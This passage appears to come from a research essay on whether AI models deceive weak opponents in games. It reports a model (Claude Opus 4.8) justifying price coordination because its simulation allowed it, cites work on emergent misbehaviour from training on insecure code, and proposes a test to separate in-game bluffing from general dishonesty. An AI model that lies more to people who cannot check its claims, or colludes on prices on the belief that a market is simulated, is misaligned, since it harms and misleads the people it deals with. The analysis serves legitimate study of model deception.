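Even after passing all these checks, a model may still treat weak and strong opponents differently, and that isn't always wrong. Tit-for-tat defects against a player who has just defected, which most people would consider fair. A tutor who goes more slowly with a beginner is doing the job well. Neither example excuses a model that lies more to people who can't check what it tells them.

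One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the policy would still work if the other player knew about it. Retaliation works better when a potential cheat expects it, and a beginner who learns that a tutor simplified an explanation has no reason to object. But a policy of lying to people who can't check works only if they don't find out.

Bargaining is a harder case. A seller who notices that a buyer concedes quickly may hold out for a higher price. The buyer could know this and still choose to trade, perhaps with a better agent next time. Another seller may hide the price in a complicated discount because the buyer is bad at arithmetic. Both sellers profit from a weak opponent, but the discount works only if the buyer misunderstands the offer.

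Weak players can also be unreliable. If a model stops trusting a player that keeps losing track of the board and accidentally breaking agreements, it is responding to that player's record. Withdrawing trust before the first move because of the player's name would be unfair, at least when the name doesn't indicate how often the player keeps its word.

Some people will object that none of this matters for bluffing inside a game. Poker players accept that others will try to mislead them about their cards, and someone who bluffs at poker may still be careful to pay their debts. On this view, a false promise in So Long Sucker is a move the rules allow, and it is weak evidence of whether the same model will be honest when it explains a tax form.

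Research on how bad behaviour spreads offers some support for this. Kaplan describes work by Betley and colleagues in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated questions. The same code had little effect when the training data presented it as serving an educational purpose. Lying that everyone understands to be part of a game might likewise not spread to a model's behaviour outside the game.

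A poker player knows when the game is over, but a model may not, because a simulated market and a real one can look the same to an agent that sees only messages and prices. Claude Opus 4.8 justified coordinating prices partly by noting that its simulation allowed it. If a model mistook a real market for a simulation, it might behave the same way there.

The rules allow bluffing against every opponent, so they don't explain why a model would bluff more against weak ones. It may do so because weak opponents are easier to fool, in which case bluffing more against them would be a best response.

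An experimenter could test whether the behaviour is limited to the game by using the same labels in a sale where the rules require truthful answers about the goods. If labelling the opponent as weak led to more lies in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the sale, that would be good support for the view that the lies are bluffing as part of the game. If it led to more lies in both, that view would not explain the lies in the sale, where the rules forbid them.
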